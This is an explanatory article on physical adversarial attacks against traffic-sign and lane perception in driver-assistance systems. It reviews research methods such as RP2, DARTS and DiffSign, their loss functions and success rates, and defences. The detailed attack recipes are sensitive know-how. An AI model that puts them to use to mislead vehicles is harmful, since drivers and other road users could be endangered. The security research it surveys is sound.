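# Attacks on traffic sign, lane and road-marking perception in driver assistance

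## How driver assistance reads signs and road markings

Driver-assistance systems warn, control speed or steer while a human driver remains responsible for the car. Many depend on a camera behind the windscreen, which supplies images for traffic sign recognition and lane centring. Traffic sign recognition finds and identifies signs, then passes the result to the display or the speed control. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the detected lane. Since at least 2017, researchers have shown that stickers, posters, tape or paint can make such systems display the wrong speed limit, miss a stop sign, register a sign that does not exist or steer a car out of its lane. Most of the work on signs used research models in the laboratory, while a smaller part used production systems, meaning those in cars and devices on sale.

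Sign-reading cameras are now common in cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 and found direct evidence that 13 of the brands offer these cameras.

### Who has to watch the road

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, and *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains them in plain language. At Level 0, the car gives at most warnings and momentary interventions. At Level 1, it continuously controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. At these three levels, the driver drives and must watch the road. At Level 3, the system drives, but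 the person behind the wheel must be ready to take over on request. Levels 4 and 5 need no human driver, though Level 4 works only within limited service areas, while Level 5 works on all roads.

The level applies to whichever feature is engaged at the moment, so one car can move between levels during a trip. It defines the driver's role regardless of how well the driver performs it, so someone who stops watching while the car steers at Level 2 is still the driver under the standard. A display that shows the speed limit falls outside the taxonomy because it automates nothing, but the same speed-limit reading can set the car's speed when cruise control is running at Level 1 or 2.

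### From a speed-limit sign to the dashboard

Suppose a car approaches a 50 km/h sign. The camera records the scene many times a second, and software first converts each raw image into a form that a neural network can process. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that in a 2018 Tesla this step included tone mapping, which compresses the brightness range of the image.

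Next, a detector network outputs boxes around possible signs, with a score for each, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. Classification then assigns a type, such as "speed limit 50", to each remaining box. One-stage detectors such as YOLO find and classify signs in a single pass and are fast. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them. They are slower but have a reputation for accuracy. Some designs instead pass the cropped sign to a separate classifier.

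Tracking then links the boxes from successive images, so the system does not lose a sign when it fails to detect it in one image. According to Wang and colleagues, tracking typically holds a detection for less than three seconds; many production systems also use spatial memorisation, which keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed its location.

The function that then receives the number "50" determines how the car uses it. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2025), which the European car-safety rating programme has applied since January 2026, distinguishes several functions. An information function shows the limit, taken from the camera, a map or both. A warning function alerts the driver when the car exceeds it. An intelligent speed limiter caps the car's speed at the limit, while intelligent adaptive cruise control makes the limit the car's cruising speed. For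 the last two, manufacturers may choose whether the driver has to confirm the new value first.

The effect of a misread sign depends on how the car uses the reading. Suppose the system reads a 50 sign as 80. If the car only displays the limit and warns of speeding, the driver sees the wrong number and gets no warning until 80. A speed limiter raises its cap, but the car goes no faster unless the driver presses the accelerator. With intelligent cruise control and no confirmation step, the car starts accelerating towards 80 as soon as traffic allows. If the system instead reads an 80 sign as 50, the car slows down or, under Euro NCAP's rules, at least warns the driver within 30 seconds. The driver can override the lower speed by pressing the accelerator harder.

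A stop sign doesn't give cruise control a speed to set, and in many cars recognising one changes only the display. Wang and colleagues cite Tesla as an example of a carmaker whose cars try to react automatically to the signs they read.

### From a lane line to the steering wheel

Several functions use lane lines. Lane departure warning alerts a driver who is about to drift across a line, and lane keeping assist corrects the car's heading at that moment. Lane centring steers continuously, so it is the most exposed to errors in detecting the lines.

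*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the typical design of lane-following software at the time. The software crops the camera image to the stretch of road ahead. A neural network marks points along the lane lines, and a curve-fitting step joins the points into smooth curves. Because lane lines change little from one image to the next, many of these networks also use information from earlier images to steady the result. The software then plots a desired path, usually midway between the left and right curves.

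A controller calculates the steering angle needed to follow this path. One common kind, proportional-integral-derivative control, responds to the present error, the error accumulated so far and its rate of change. The other common kind, model predictive control, predicts the car's motion a short way ahead and selects the steering that keeps the car closest to the path within its physical limits.

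A limit between the controller and the wheels restricts how fast the steering can change. In the system that Sato and colleagues tested, it was 0.25 degrees per 10-millisecond control step. Even if an error in one image makes the controller command a 90-degree turn, the steering can change by at most 1.25 degrees in the five steps before the next image, and at 45 mph the car moves sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. A single bad image therefore has almost no effect, but an error that persists from image to image can still take the car out of its lane, because the limit allows 25 degrees of change over a full second. Each small movement also changes the camera's view, which an attacker has to allow for when designing a mark on the road.

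### Adversarial examples, access and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a neural network gives a wrong output. In the standard illustration, which Tencent Keen Security Lab reproduce from a 2014 paper by Goodfellow and others, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After noise too faint for a person to notice was added, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

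Finding such noise is an optimisation problem. Given an image x, the attacker looks for the alteration δ that makes s(x + δ), the network's score for the wrong answer, as large as possible while δ stays within some bound, such as the outline of a sticker. An attacker who has the network's internal parameters can calculate which way to change each pixel to raise the score, take a small step in that direction and repeat, often thousands of times.

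An attacker with white-box access knows the internal workings of the model under attack. Sato and colleagues assume this access for lane centring, arguing that an attacker could buy or rent the same car and reverse-engineer it, or could target a system whose code is public. With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. They can still try one alteration after another and keep those that move the output towards the result they want, but this is slow on a real car. Tencent Keen Security Lab had full control of a Tesla's driving computer but had to treat the networks as black boxes because some layers were in a private compiled format. Each trial took at least a second, which ruled out the slower search methods.

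Attackers usually get around a closed system by using a surrogate, a model to which they have white-box access. They design the pattern on the surrogate and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Transfer is possible because networks trained for the same task on similar pictures tend to share some mistakes. However, a sticker that works on a public research model may have no effect on a car. Wang and colleagues consider transfer attacks the most realistic setting for sign recognition, since the popular commercial systems are closed and no general method exists for reverse-engineering them.

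The camera records a printed pattern from changing distances and angles and in changing light, so a pattern tuned to one photograph is likely to fail in the next image. Designers therefore simulate many views and search for the δ that gives the largest average s across them. This method is called expectation over transformation.

### Four goals of an attack

A misclassification attack alters a sign so that the system detects it but reads it as a different sign, as when stickers on a 30 sign make the dashboard show 80. A hiding attack alters a sign so that the system does not detect it, as when a car approaches a stop sign and its display shows nothing. An appearing attack places a pattern that the system detects as a sign but people do not recognize as one. For example, a poster in a shop window might make every passing car of a certain model display a stop sign.

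Lane misdirection happens on the road surface. A false-lane attack creates a line where none exists. For example, the system might mistake a few pale marks across a junction for the continuation of a lane line and steer the car to the wrong side. A road patch is a printed or painted area that shifts the lines the system detects in a properly marked lane.

Each of these goals requires a different calculation. To make a sign read as another sign, the attacker has to raise the other sign's class score above the rest. To hide a sign, the attacker has to push the score of every box around it below the detection threshold, while creating a false sign takes only one box above the threshold. Lane attacks have to bend the lane curve that the system detects, and Sato and colleagues found that the score-based methods from sign attacks did not carry over directly.

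### Production systems in 2026

The pipelines above work in separate steps, each producing a readable result such as a box, a sign type or a lane curve. Carmakers are now replacing much of this with end-to-end networks, which take in camera images, sometimes with other sensor data, and output a driving path or the steering and acceleration directly. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) dates the turning point to version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in 2024, when a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. By 2018 Tesla already used one large network for many perception tasks, including lane detection, but conventional code still built a map from the network's outputs and chose the steering.

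The driver is still responsible for the car, even though the networks have improved. Huang (2026) reports in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* that carmakers are concentrating on "Level 2+" systems that imitate Level 3 performance, and Autohaus reports in *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* that Mercedes and BMW have given up Level 3 for the time being. Mercedes instead offers MB.Drive Assist Pro, which King (2026) reviewed in November as a "Level 2++" system in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*. SAE International's scale has no "plus" levels, so these cars are at Level 2 and the driver has to supervise them throughout.

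Openpilot, driver-assistance software that the company comma develops largely in the open, offers the clearest public view of the new design. Its driving models have steered without reference to lane lines since 2021. A hand-built model predictive controller remained in use for some years, first in the car and then in training, until comma replaced it with a learned planner in *openpilot 0.10* in 2025. According to *openpilot 0.11*, a network in the next version still predicts lane lines and road edges, but only to draw them on the screen.

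The openpilot that Sato and colleagues attacked in 2020 steered by its lane curves, so their results do not automatically apply to the current version. The lane lines on the display, whether bent or straight, are no longer evidence of where the car will steer. However, the road markings still appear in the camera image, and a network that learned from human drivers, who mostly follow lane markings, has probably learned to use them too.

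End-to-end driving models may make an attack pattern easier to calculate for an attacker with white-box access. In the older design, the attacker could not trace the steering angle back through the controller to individual pixels, so Sato and colleagues had to target the shape of the lane instead. Earlier attacks on end-to-end research models targeted the steering angle directly. The attacker would still need to get white-box access to a commercial car's model, and the pattern would have to work with more context, since openpilot's driving policy takes in two seconds of images at a time. Public models might serve as surrogates, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo, an end-to-end driving model that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe as open source.

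Some manufacturers keep the older kind of software as a safeguard. NVIDIA describes its system for the Mercedes CLA as an end-to-end stack for core driving with a parallel "classical safety stack". Accounts differ on how the two work together. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that NVIDIA's design falls back on the classical stack when confidence in the end-to-end one drops. At a September 2026 industry summit covered in 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), NVIDIA's Matt Cragun presented an arrangement in which both stacks propose a path and a further layer picks one. The difference could matter a good deal under attack, because a fallback that waits for low confidence might never trigger on an error like the panda image, which the classifier labelled a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Comparing two paths looks more robust, provided the same mark does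 not fool both stacks.

Sign reading has changed less than steering. Nebot and Berrio Perez list how Tesla's system interprets speed signs among the behaviours it still needs to improve, for instance when it obeys a lower limit outside the hours when it applies. Euro NCAP gives points for speed assistance only if the car shows the driver the current limit as a traffic sign. A car that drives end to end therefore still needs a function that outputs a specific speed limit, and an attacker can still target that output.

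## Stickers that make a sign classifier read the wrong sign

A sign classifier gives picture x the label f(x). When x shows a clean sign that the classifier labels correctly, f(x) = y, where y is the sign's true label. A misclassification attack succeeds if the system still detects the sign in x′, a picture taken after the sign is altered, but f(x′) ≠ y.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x′) = y*, where y* is a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. If an attacker wants a stop sign to be read as a 45 mph limit and the classifier outputs "yield", the attack fails as a targeted attack but would count as a success for an untargeted one. The untargeted success rate is therefore at least as high as the targeted rate on the same images.

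### How a shift in scores flips the label

A classifier computes a raw score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into confidences that add up to 100% by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

In a made-up example, a classifier with three labels gives a clean stop sign scores of 5.0 for "stop", 2.0 for "speed limit 45" and 1.0 for "yield", which softmax converts to confidences of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Stickers then lower the "stop" score by 1.6 to 3.4 and raise the "speed limit 45" score by 2.0 to 4.0, so the confidences become 34.3%, 62.6% and 3.1%. The predicted label changes because the two shifts add up to 3.6, which is more than the original gap of 3.0 between "stop" and "speed limit 45".

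The same stickers seen from a sharper angle might shift the two scores by 1.2 and 1.6, or 2.8 in total. "Stop" then scores higher, 3.8 to 3.6, and the attack fails in that image, although the confidence in "stop" has dropped to 53%.

Attackers measure their progress with a loss, J, which falls as the classifier's confidence in their target label rises. J is often the negative natural logarithm of that confidence. In the successful case above, it falls from 3.07 to 0.47.

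### Robust Physical Perturbations

The best-known method for designing such stickers comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They called it Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It searches for the alteration δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(δ) + the average over views i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

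M is the mask, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the classifier's input. Multiplying δ by M removes every change where M is zero, so the search can alter only sticker-shaped patches of the sign. The team disguised some of the changes by shaping the masks like graffiti, which people often see on signs and ignore. The mask's position also affected the results, and the team guessed that a sign has strong and weak features for a classifier.

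λ‖M·δ‖ is the size penalty. It grows with the total amount of change, and the attacker sets λ high to get a fainter pattern or low to get a stronger one.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances between that colour and every printable colour. If the colour exactly matches a printable one, one distance is zero, so the product is zero.

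The last term, a form of expectation over transformation, averages the loss toward the chosen label y* over many views of the sign. Tᵢ distorts the pattern the same way the sign is distorted in view i. In the worked example, changes that help at the sharper angle also lower the average. Eykholt and colleagues used synthetic variations in cropping, brightness and perspective. They also used real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, because they thought simulated views alone would miss some physical effects.

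### What the classifiers read in the laboratory and from a moving car

The team built two classifiers and attacked them with white-box access. LISA-CNN was a small network for the 17 most common sign types in LISA, a dataset of US signs, and had 91% accuracy on the test images. The team trained the other, GTSRB-CNN, on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, and it reached 95.7% accuracy. The team had no German stop signs for its experiments, so it replaced those in the dataset with American ones.

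Some attacks used a poster showing the whole sign with faint alterations. Others put stickers on a real stop sign, either black and white blocks ("camouflage art") or the words "love" and "hate" styled as graffiti.

In the laboratory, the team photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by tests, it mounted a phone on a car and filmed while driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet away. It then ran the classifier on every tenth frame. A misreading counted only if the classifier had read the clean sign correctly under the same conditions.

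| Alteration | Classifier | Wrong label sought | Laboratory success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign poster | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Camouflage art stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| "Love/hate" stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | not reported |
| Right-turn poster | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | not reported |
| Camouflage art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

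These are all targeted rates, which count only the images that the classifier read as the attacker's chosen sign. The right-turn poster missed its target in four of the 15 images, but the classifier still misread the sign, once as "yield" and three times as "added lane". With the "love/hate" stickers, the classifier read the stop sign correctly in four of the five misses.

Some attacks succeeded only narrowly. With the art stickers at 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" 37% confidence and "stop" 31%. A system that discards low-confidence readings would have rejected that one but kept most of GTSRB-CNN's errors, which reached 99% confidence at 25 feet and beyond.

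A more serious weakness is that the team cropped the sign out of every image by hand, to match the pictures it had used to design the pattern. When it retested the art stickers with partly random crops, the targeted rate fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The untargeted rates were 90% and 100%, respectively. Software in a car doesn't crop a sign the same way every time, so these figures are probably a better guide than the ones in the table.

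*Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) reproduces the art-sticker attack on LISA-CNN, the same classifier as in the original attack, with 95.6% targeted and 100% untargeted success.

### The study did not fool a car

In the drive-by tests, the car only carried the phone that recorded the signs, and the team ran the frames through its own classifiers. Many press accounts wrongly say that the stickers fooled a self-driving car, and some wrongly say that it was a Tesla. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, where two of the researchers worked, describes the target as "the researchers' road sign classifier" in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* (2017).

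In an early article, *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, Morris (2017) correctly reported that the demonstration used no commercial system. The article also quoted the team's FAQ, where the researchers wrote that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars."

Some news reports wrongly described the sticker study as an attack on an actual car. According to SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report*, the team had "tricked self-driving cars" in every test of the stop sign poster. In 2019 MIT Technology Review wrote that co-author Dawn Song had tricked "a self-driving car". ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape* described the stickers as setting an automated car in motion. BGR presented the study as an earlier case of fooling a Tesla in Autopilot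 mode, and RT's *Hackers trick Tesla into breaking speed limit by 50mph* said Song had "tricked a Tesla". The ITPro and RT stories were about a separate test in which the security company McAfee did use Teslas, which may be why the two experiments were confused.

The 2017 study doesn't show how a production system would have read the sign. Tests of commercial sign recognition came later, and UC Irvine (2025) reported that cheap attacks could hide signs from some systems and make others detect signs that weren't there.

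### The objection from distance and angle

In July 2017, the same month RP2 appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that altered signs would rarely matter on the road. If a pattern works only from a narrow range of distances and angles, the system will read most frames correctly as the car approaches, and a majority vote over recent frames will give the right answer.

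In one study, researchers altered pictures of stop signs with three standard methods, printed them and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They measured the destruction rate, the share of altered pictures that no longer fooled the classifier after being printed and photographed. For patterns designed against a traffic sign classifier, the rate ranged from 60% to 90% at the shorter distance, depending on the method, and from 22% to 100% at the longer one. In a road test of patterns designed against a detector, the detector rarely misread the altered signs. In the one case the study describes, it mistook a stop sign for a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in the rest.

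This is weak evidence about classifiers. The three methods tune a pattern to a single picture without trying to make it work from other views. Lu and colleagues also scored every print with YOLO, a detector, including the prints designed to fool the classifier. Their figures therefore can't separate the effect of distance from a pattern's failure to transfer to a different kind of network. YOLO also found only 30% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, so it is hard to tell a successful attack from an ordinary miss.

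Athalye (2017) replied within five days in *Robust adversarial inputs* and confirmed part of the objection. An altered photograph of a cat, which a classifier had taken for a desktop computer, no longer fooled the classifier when enlarged by just 0.2%. He then found a single pattern that worked across many random scales, rotations and shifts. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) describes the method in full. David Forsyth, one of Lu's co-authors, told the news site Quartz that "the correct conclusion is 'more research is needed'" (*Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*).

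For classifiers, the RP2 drive-by results are fairly good evidence against the objection. As the car approached, the classifier gave the attacker's label for between 84.8% and 100% of the sampled frames, so a majority vote over them would have returned the wrong sign. In the RP2 laboratory tests, the attack failed mostly at close range, whereas Lu and colleagues expected attacks to be weaker from far away. All five failures with the "love/hate" stickers came at 10 feet or less, and the classifier read every image from 15 to 40 feet as "speed limit 45".

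Eykholt and colleagues cropped the frames by hand, so their result doesn't extend to a system that has to find the sign first. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and co-authors showed in a second 2017 paper that the RP2 stickers did not fool the leading detectors of the time. Other researchers then designed attacks specifically for detectors.

### From thumbnail to full-size sign, and from logo to sign

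Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, cropped the signs automatically instead of by hand. Their software searched each video frame for circles, cropped any it found and shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels, the input size of their classifier.

That small input also made the attack easier to compute. The team shrank a picture of the sign to 32 × 32 pixels, calculated the alteration at that size, then enlarged the alteration to match the original picture and added it. Each pixel of the alteration becomes a broad blotch on the printed sign, which the camera and cropping software on the road shrink back to roughly one pixel in the image the classifier receives.

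Resizing the pattern twice blurs it, so the search simulated random resizing, along with changes in perspective and brightness. It also set a minimum strength for the alteration, because a very faint one can vanish when printed and filmed. The attacker needed only one picture of the sign, whereas RP2 used many photographs.

DARTS used a loss based on the classifier's raw scores. The loss measures how far the attacker's target label trails the highest-scoring other label, and it keeps falling until the target leads by a margin K. In the worked example, "speed limit 45" ended up ahead by 0.6. With K set to 2, the search would continue until the lead was 2.0, which leaves some room for the lead to shrink when the camera sees the sign from a bad angle.

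In drive-by tests that began about 25 metres away, the software read two altered speed-limit signs as the different limit the team had chosen in an average of 92.8% of the frames in which it detected a sign. The team had picked both signs because they did well in simulation. Only 54% of all 440 digital attempts succeeded, even before any simulated change of view.

Selection had an even larger effect on transfer. When the team tried the same attacks on a second network trained on the same data, 7% of the digital attempts worked, but the best printed sign had a 96.7% success rate in the drive-by footage. Some patterns therefore transfer very well, but an attacker who can't test on the target car has no sure way to know which ones.

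Sitawarin and colleagues also altered pictures that aren't traffic signs, an idea they presented in a shorter paper, *Rogue Signs* (2018). A classifier trained only on traffic signs gives any picture a traffic-sign label. Normally the confidence is low and the label changes from frame to frame, so the system can discard the reading. For example, the classifier labelled an ordinary round logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, and the system rejected it. After they altered the logo, the classifier labelled it "stop" with a confidence of 1.0. This is an appearing attack, and it uses the same kind of calculation as a misclassification attack.

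In the drive-by tests in *Rogue Signs*, the attack success rate was 95.7% for altered traffic signs, 95.2% for blank round signs filled with coloured shapes or text, and 56.6% for logos. The abstract's figure of over 95% therefore doesn't apply to logos. The fuller DARTS paper reports 52.5% for logos and suggests that the chosen logo may have had a difficult target label.

Adversarial training, a defence that adds altered images with correct labels to the training data, worked less well against logos. It cut the digital success rate for altered traffic signs from 54% to 2.5%, but logos still succeeded 11% of the time.

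DARTS includes one attack that no such training can stop, because the classifier makes no mistake to correct. The attack uses lenticular prints, like postcards that change as you tilt them, which can show one sign to the driver and another to a camera at a different height. In indoor photographs, the classifier correctly labelled whichever sign was visible from the camera's position.

### Better concealment and newer networks

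The 2017 and 2018 experiments used small networks and stickers that were often easy to see. Researchers have recently tried to make the alterations harder to notice and tested them on larger models.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, confined the pattern to a thin ring around the edge of the sign, leaving the number or symbol in the middle untouched. The ring is generated by a neural network trained to lower the classifier's score for the correct label while matching the sign's colours and textures. The attack is untargeted. On digital images, its best success rates against four classifiers (ResNet18, ResNet50, MobileNetV3 and a version of GTSRB-CNN) ranged from 80% to 92%.

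The evidence that the ring is hard to notice is mixed. The altered images scored 0.93 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. An older attack that imitates shadows scored 0.82, but a plain square patch scored 0.96. The team calculated these scores by formula and reports no test with human viewers. Its training method also allows an average colour difference of up to 12 units between the ring and its background, although the paper's own guide describes differences of 10 or more as "clearly noticeable".

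For the physical test, Ji and colleagues printed the patterns designed on GTSRB-CNN that transferred best to other networks. They photographed the prints with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and cropped the images. GTSRB-CNN misread 78.3% of the images, and the other three networks misread between 43% and 52%. The attack succeeded less often at greater distances, which may be partly because the prints were on A4 paper, much smaller than a real sign. Nobody tested the patterns from a moving car, so the study shows an advance over RP2 in concealment but not in range.

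Some recent attacks are much cruder. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports that plain black or white stickers, placed in the same position on each sign, made the classifier misread every sign tested, with up to 90% confidence in the wrong label. The stickers were added only digitally, to Street View images, and the classifier was again LISA-CNN.

RP2 still works on some newer architectures. For *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers put RP2 patches on a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances of up to 4.6 metres. They tested four networks on the photographs, including two vision transformers, a newer design than the networks of 2017. The networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 with the paper's defence, which uses a vision-language model during training.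 Sixteen readings of one sign are a small sample, and the researchers didn't test an attacker who designs the patches against the defended network.

An attacker may not need to leave anything visible on the sign. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) displayed an image in near-infrared light, which people can't see, using a persistence-of-vision display, whose fast-moving lights look like a continuous picture. They report high attack success rates on two signs and 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. An attacker could also change the image or switch it on remotely, while a sticker stays in place for anyone to inspect.

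Some researchers now look for defences with mathematical guarantees, because new attacks keep breaking defences that had only been tested. PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with one mask and then with two, and classifies each version. If every two-mask version gets the correct label, no patch up to a given size can change the result. The method works poorly on traffic signs, since a mask large enough to cover a patch can also hide the digits of a speed limit. With an ordinarily trained network, PatchCleanser could guarantee the correct label for only 1.7% to 4.8% of the images in the German benchmark, according to *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026). Training the network to account for the masks raised that to between 53.5% and 60%. The guarantee covers only patches that fit under a mask, and a mask large enough to cover Ji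 and colleagues' ring would also cover the sign.

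## Hiding real signs and making false ones appear

The RP2 stickers that fooled classifiers on cropped pictures failed against YOLO and Faster R-CNN, detectors that have to find the sign themselves. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and co-authors suggested that this happened because a detector draws its own box around the sign, and the box is not very accurate. A pattern therefore has to survive small shifts of the box as well as changes in distance, angle and light.

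### How a detector scores a sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted RP2 to attack YOLO v2. This detector divides an image into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in total. For every box it outputs a confidence that the box contains some object, and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. The box's score for "stop sign" is the product of the two:

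score = box confidence × probability of "stop sign"

The team set the detection threshold at 0.1. Where several boxes above the threshold overlap, the software keeps only the one with the highest score, a step called non-maximum suppression.

Suppose three boxes cover a stop sign, with scores of 0.86, 0.54 and 0.24. The detector reports the first and suppresses the other two. If an attacker lowers only the first score, to 0.05, the detector simply reports the second box instead. A hiding attack has to bring down all three. The loss that the team minimised is therefore the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the image:

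J = maximum, over all cells and boxes, of the stop-sign score

Each step of the search pushes down whichever box is leading at that point, until none reaches the threshold.

An appearing attack starts with a surface such as a bare wall, where every score is close to zero. The team's loss function first raises one box's confidence to 0.2, then raises the probability of "stop sign" in that box. Once that probability reaches 50%, the score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is high enough for the detector to report a stop sign.

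As a car approaches, the sign grows and moves from one grid cell of the image to another, so the pattern also has to cause errors in different parts of the network's output. The team's first patterns failed when the sign moved from its original position, which the team solved by placing and rotating the sign at random during the search.

A sign's surroundings also affect whether a detector recognizes it. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) hid a stop sign from YOLO v3 in 92.4% of frames indoors but in only 53% outdoors, where stop signs normally stand. Removing the sign's pole raised the outdoor rate to 76.6%. The abstract gives the indoor rate, which is the least relevant to real roads.

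### Four attacks on research detectors

Eykholt and colleagues' main additions to RP2 were the new loss and the random placement. They also ran their videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to design the patterns. A poster covering the whole stop sign hid it in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors, while stickers hid it in 18.9% of frames outdoors. These figures may overstate the attack's success, because that version of Faster R-CNN by default reports only objects scoring at least 80%, so a sign detected with a lower score would have counted as hidden.

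*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) attacked Faster R-CNN directly. This detector may propose several overlapping regions for one sign, and the paper's new idea was to attack the classification of all of them at once. A pruning step between the proposal and classification stages blocks the usual calculation of how each pixel affects the result, so in every round the team ran the first stage, kept the surviving regions fixed and adjusted the pattern to attack their classification.

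The team altered three stop signs so that the detector would identify one as a person, one as a sports ball and one as anything but a stop sign. In the drive-by tests, the detector most often missed the altered signs entirely. It identified the "person" sign as a person in 190 of 405 frames, as a stop sign in one and as nothing in 214. A real stop sign stood beside each altered one, and the detector found it in every frame, so distance and light can't explain the failures. The attack transferred poorly to other detectors, and six of the seven tested found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs of the third sign.

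Zhao and colleagues also optimised their hiding attack to increase the difference between the network's internal responses to the altered sign and the clean one, aiming to disrupt the detector earlier in its processing. Simulating realistic street backgrounds had already raised average outdoor success from 31% to 53%, and this change raised it to 60%. For the appearing attack, they nested one pattern inside another so that the centre works at close range and the whole poster from further away.

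Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, added camera blur and loss of resolution to the simulated views. They attacked YOLO v5, which outputs 25,200 boxes for a typical image, so they also filtered out boxes that had little to do with the sign.

| Study | Goal | Detector | Approach | Frames in which it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Hiding, with stickers | YOLO v2 | Outdoors, from 9 m | 63.5% |
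| Eykholt and colleagues | Appearing | YOLO v2 | Indoors, within 3 m | 25–79% |
| Chen and colleagues | Hiding or any wrong label | Faster R-CNN | Driving, from about 60 m | 99.8–100% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Hiding | YOLO v3 | Driving, from 25 m | 60–75% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Appearing | YOLO v3 | Driving, from 25 m | 63–81% |
| Jia and colleagues | Hiding | YOLO v5 | Driving, from 30 m | 96.5% |
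| Jia and colleagues | Appearing | YOLO v5 | Driving, from 30 m | 60.5% |

These are all frame-level results. The researchers recorded the approach on camera and ran the video through a detector they had downloaded or trained themselves. Driving speeds were at most 30 km/h. The rows don't measure steady progress, because the signs, detectors and thresholds differ between them. Eykholt and colleagues called their results on creating false detections preliminary, and Chen and colleagues pointed out that a real driving system would probably not use an off-the-shelf detector that includes sports balls among its categories.

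### DiffSign and the image generator

The patterns in these attacks tend to look like coloured noise, which makes a false sign easier to notice. Sitawarin and colleagues disguised false signs as logos in 2018, but only against a classifier. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, did this against detectors with a method called DiffSign. It uses a text-to-image diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce a picture that fits a written prompt.

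The prompt describes the target sign but replaces the features people use to recognise it. For a stop sign, it might specify a painted ghost instead of the word "STOP". The generator draws a first picture. The software then cuts out the main object, distorts it to mimic a change of viewpoint, and pastes it into a road scene. Without this cropping, the search tends to create extra "signs" in the background of the picture, where they are no use to the attacker.

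YOLO v5 then scores the scene. The detection loss takes the boxes that overlap most with the pasted object and averages this quantity over them:

max(0, T − c)²

Here c is a box's score for the target sign and T is the detection threshold. If T were 0.25, boxes scoring 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40 would give (0.04 + 0.01 + 0) / 3, or about 0.017. The third box adds nothing because it is already above the threshold, so the search concentrates on the other two.

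A second loss helps keep the picture looking like a ghost. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, to compare the picture with only the ghost part of the prompt. The search minimises the CLIP loss plus λ times the detection loss, where λ sets the balance between looking like a ghost and being detected as a stop sign.

Earlier attacks adjusted the pixels directly. DiffSign adjusts the starting noise and one of the generator's text inputs, then regenerates the image. Because every candidate comes from the generator, the results look more like street art than static.

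The generator was trained on many American stop signs but few Chinese speed-limit signs. For the Chinese signs, the search therefore converts a picture of a real sign back into noise, starts from that noise, and varies the wording of the prompt. In simulation, this raised the success rate from 14.6% to 82.5%.

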